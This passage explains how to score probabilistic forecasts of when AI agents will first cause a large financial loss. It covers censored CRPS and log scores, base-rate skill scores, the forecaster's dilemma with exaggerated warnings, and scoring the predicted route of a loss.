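The CRPS values below assume that A's and B's probabilities rise in a straight line within each year from the start of 2025. If nothing happens by the end of 2026, A scores 52 days and B scores 8. If the loss comes in mid-2026, A scores 80 days and B scores 126. If it comes on the last day of 2026, B still scores about 8 days, although its Brier score for the end-of-2026 question would be the full 0.608. The CRPS therefore depends much less than the Brier score on which side of one deadline the loss falls.

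Leaving out the cases in which nothing has happened yet favors forecasters who predict events too early. Taggart and colleagues simulated forecasters who predicted when each of 10,000 products would fail. After four months, about 21% had failed. On those products alone, a forecaster who systematically expected failures too early scored 0.237, while one whose probabilities were correct scored 0.315 (lower is better). Scoring every product up to six months gave the forecaster with correct probabilities the better score, 0.232 against 0.275. Judging forecasters only on the attack types that have already caused a large loss would favor early predictions in the same way.

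The survival-CRPS, a published formula designed for medical data, counts dates after the scoring date only if the event has happened by then. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) argues that it is not a proper score, and it also ranked the pessimist first in the simulation by Taggart and colleagues.

The log score has a censored version. If the loss happens on a date t before the scoring date τ, the score is −ln f(t), where f is the forecaster's probability density for the date of the loss. If no loss has happened by τ, the score is −ln(1 − F(τ)), where 1 − F(τ) is the probability the forecaster gave to no loss by then.

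Observation sometimes ends at an unpredictable time, for example because an organisation stops tracking losses. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends these scores to that case by cutting off the forecast in the same way as the observation. The method assumes that, given what forecasters already know, the end of observation is unrelated to the date of the event. This assumption would fail if a tracker lost its funding because thefts had driven away its sponsors.

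Forecasters may also think the loss will never happen. The cut-off CRPS can handle this, because F(s) doesn't have to reach 100%. Taggart and colleagues prove that an average expected date can't be scored in the same way, because two forecasts can agree completely up to the scoring date and still have different averages. Organisers should ask for the median date, by which the forecaster thinks the loss is 50% likely to have happened.

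### How little one event proves

B gave a 78% chance that no loss would happen by the end of 2026, and A gave 50%. That outcome is only 1.56 times as likely under B's forecast, so if it happens, a reader who began with even odds between the two forecasts would give B's 61%. A loss during 2026 would favour A by a similar factor, since A gave it 30% and B gave it 17%.

Telling which forecaster is better takes many more questions than anyone can ask about a single event. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that over 100 questions, two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1 need a gap of more than 0.02 in their mean Brier scores before the gap is unlikely to be luck. But if one always gives the true probability and the other is always off by 0.1, the expected gap is only 0.1², or 0.01. Halving the gap that luck could explain takes four times as many questions,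 so it could take about 400 to tell these two apart.

Results from sports forecasting are similar. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated a forecasting contest among 57 people. Even if the actual winner's probabilities had been exactly right, that person would have needed about 576 matches, or nine World Cups, to have a 95% chance of finishing first.

Related questions can provide more evidence:

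| Type | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several thresholds | Will a loss exceed $1 million, $10 million or $100 million in 2027? | One huge theft answers all three |
| Yearly | If there is no such loss in 2027, will there be one in 2028? | One answer a year |
| Leading indicator | Will the next PYMNTS survey find a large company that fully allows AI to act on its own? | Exposure may rise without a loss |
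| Conditional | If an agent is publicly shown to control more than $1 million by mid-2027, will a large loss follow within a year? | No score if the condition fails |

Yearly questions mainly provide evidence sooner. A's forecast implies a 37.5% chance of a loss in 2026 if there was none in 2025. If neither year has a loss, the log scores for the two years are −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.625. These add up to −ln 0.5, the score for the whole period. Indicator questions add more evidence because they test separate beliefs, such as whether companies will raise their agents' limits. Conditional questions test whether a forecaster has correctly judged what leads to a loss.

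Scores also need a baseline for comparison, because a forecaster can score well on rare events just by knowing how rare they are. Someone who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss but 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 questions of each of these two kinds. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves to 0.15 on the coin tosses gets a better score, about 0.1. Averaging the two kinds together can therefore hide skill at predicting rare events, which is the skill that matters for large losses.

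Weather forecasters deal with this by measuring improvement over the base rate, as in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026):

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / base-rate forecast's Brier score)

Suppose a simple base-rate forecast had given the loss a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2025 and a 30% chance by the end of 2026. It would score 0.05 if nothing happened and 0.25 if the loss came in mid-2026. B's skill would be 0.49 in the first case and −0.22 in the second, while A's would be −1.9 and 0.42. Negative skill means the forecaster did worse than the base-rate forecast. Organisers have to publish the base-rate forecast beforehand, because otherwise they could choose one that makes a particular forecaster look good. The base-rate forecast is also harder to beat than the 50% baseline that Metaculus uses for yes-or-no questions,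 which anyone can usually beat on a rare event by giving it a low probability.

### Warnings without a probability

Someone who warns of a disaster every year will look right if it ever happens. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how judging forecasts only after extreme events rewards this habit. In a simulation, one forecaster made the best possible predictions and another added a large constant to every one. Across all cases, the exaggerator's average error was almost four times as large, at 2.51 compared with 0.64. But in the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator had the smaller average error, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

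People who issue warnings can face strong pressure to exaggerate. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Higher courts later cleared them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters face no penalty for false warnings if nobody checks forecasts in quiet years. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) criticises recent comparisons of weather models for making this mistake by using only the cases in which an extreme event occurred.

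The remedy is to count every warning, including those that nothing followed. If the author gave no probability, a scorer can try several. Suppose someone warns each January for six years that a large loss will happen that year, and it happens in the sixth:

| Probability the warning may have meant | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.16 |
| 17% | 0.14 |

Someone who forecast a 10% chance every year would score 0.143. The warnings score better than that only if "this will happen" is read as a probability between 10% and about 23%, much lower than most readers would take it to mean. Scorers should publish results for the whole range of possible readings, because choosing one probability afterwards would let them decide the result. For the same reason, they should record Willison's half-yearly predictions of a headline-grabbing attack as a series, even if the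 next one comes true.

A warning can be useful even if it scores poorly. A 10% chance of losing $10 million justifies some precautions, and a warning may prevent the loss by persuading owners to take them. But a warning that attackers "could" steal money can't be scored, because it gives no probability.

### A correct forecast for the wrong reason

Miessler expects a prompt injection that spreads by email. If the first large loss comes from one false invoice instead, a forecast of "a large loss" still counts as correct, because its probability covered every route. The predicted route should get a separate score, so the forecaster must divide the total probability among routes in advance.

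Suppose a forecaster gives a 22% chance of a loss in 2027, made up of 12% for crypto wallets, 6% for invoices, 3% for trading agents and 1% for anything else. A trading agent then loses $2 million. The log score for the event is −ln 0.22, or 1.51, and the score for the event and its route together is −ln 0.03, or 3.51. The difference of 2.0 is the penalty for putting most of the 22% on other routes.

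That penalty matters for the next forecast because a forecaster who was right about the total but wrong about the route may have overlooked how much money trading agents control. They should revise their estimate for trading agents before predicting when a $10 million loss will follow. A forecaster who assigned most of the 22% to trading agents deserves somewhat more trust, though a single loss is weak evidence about routes too.
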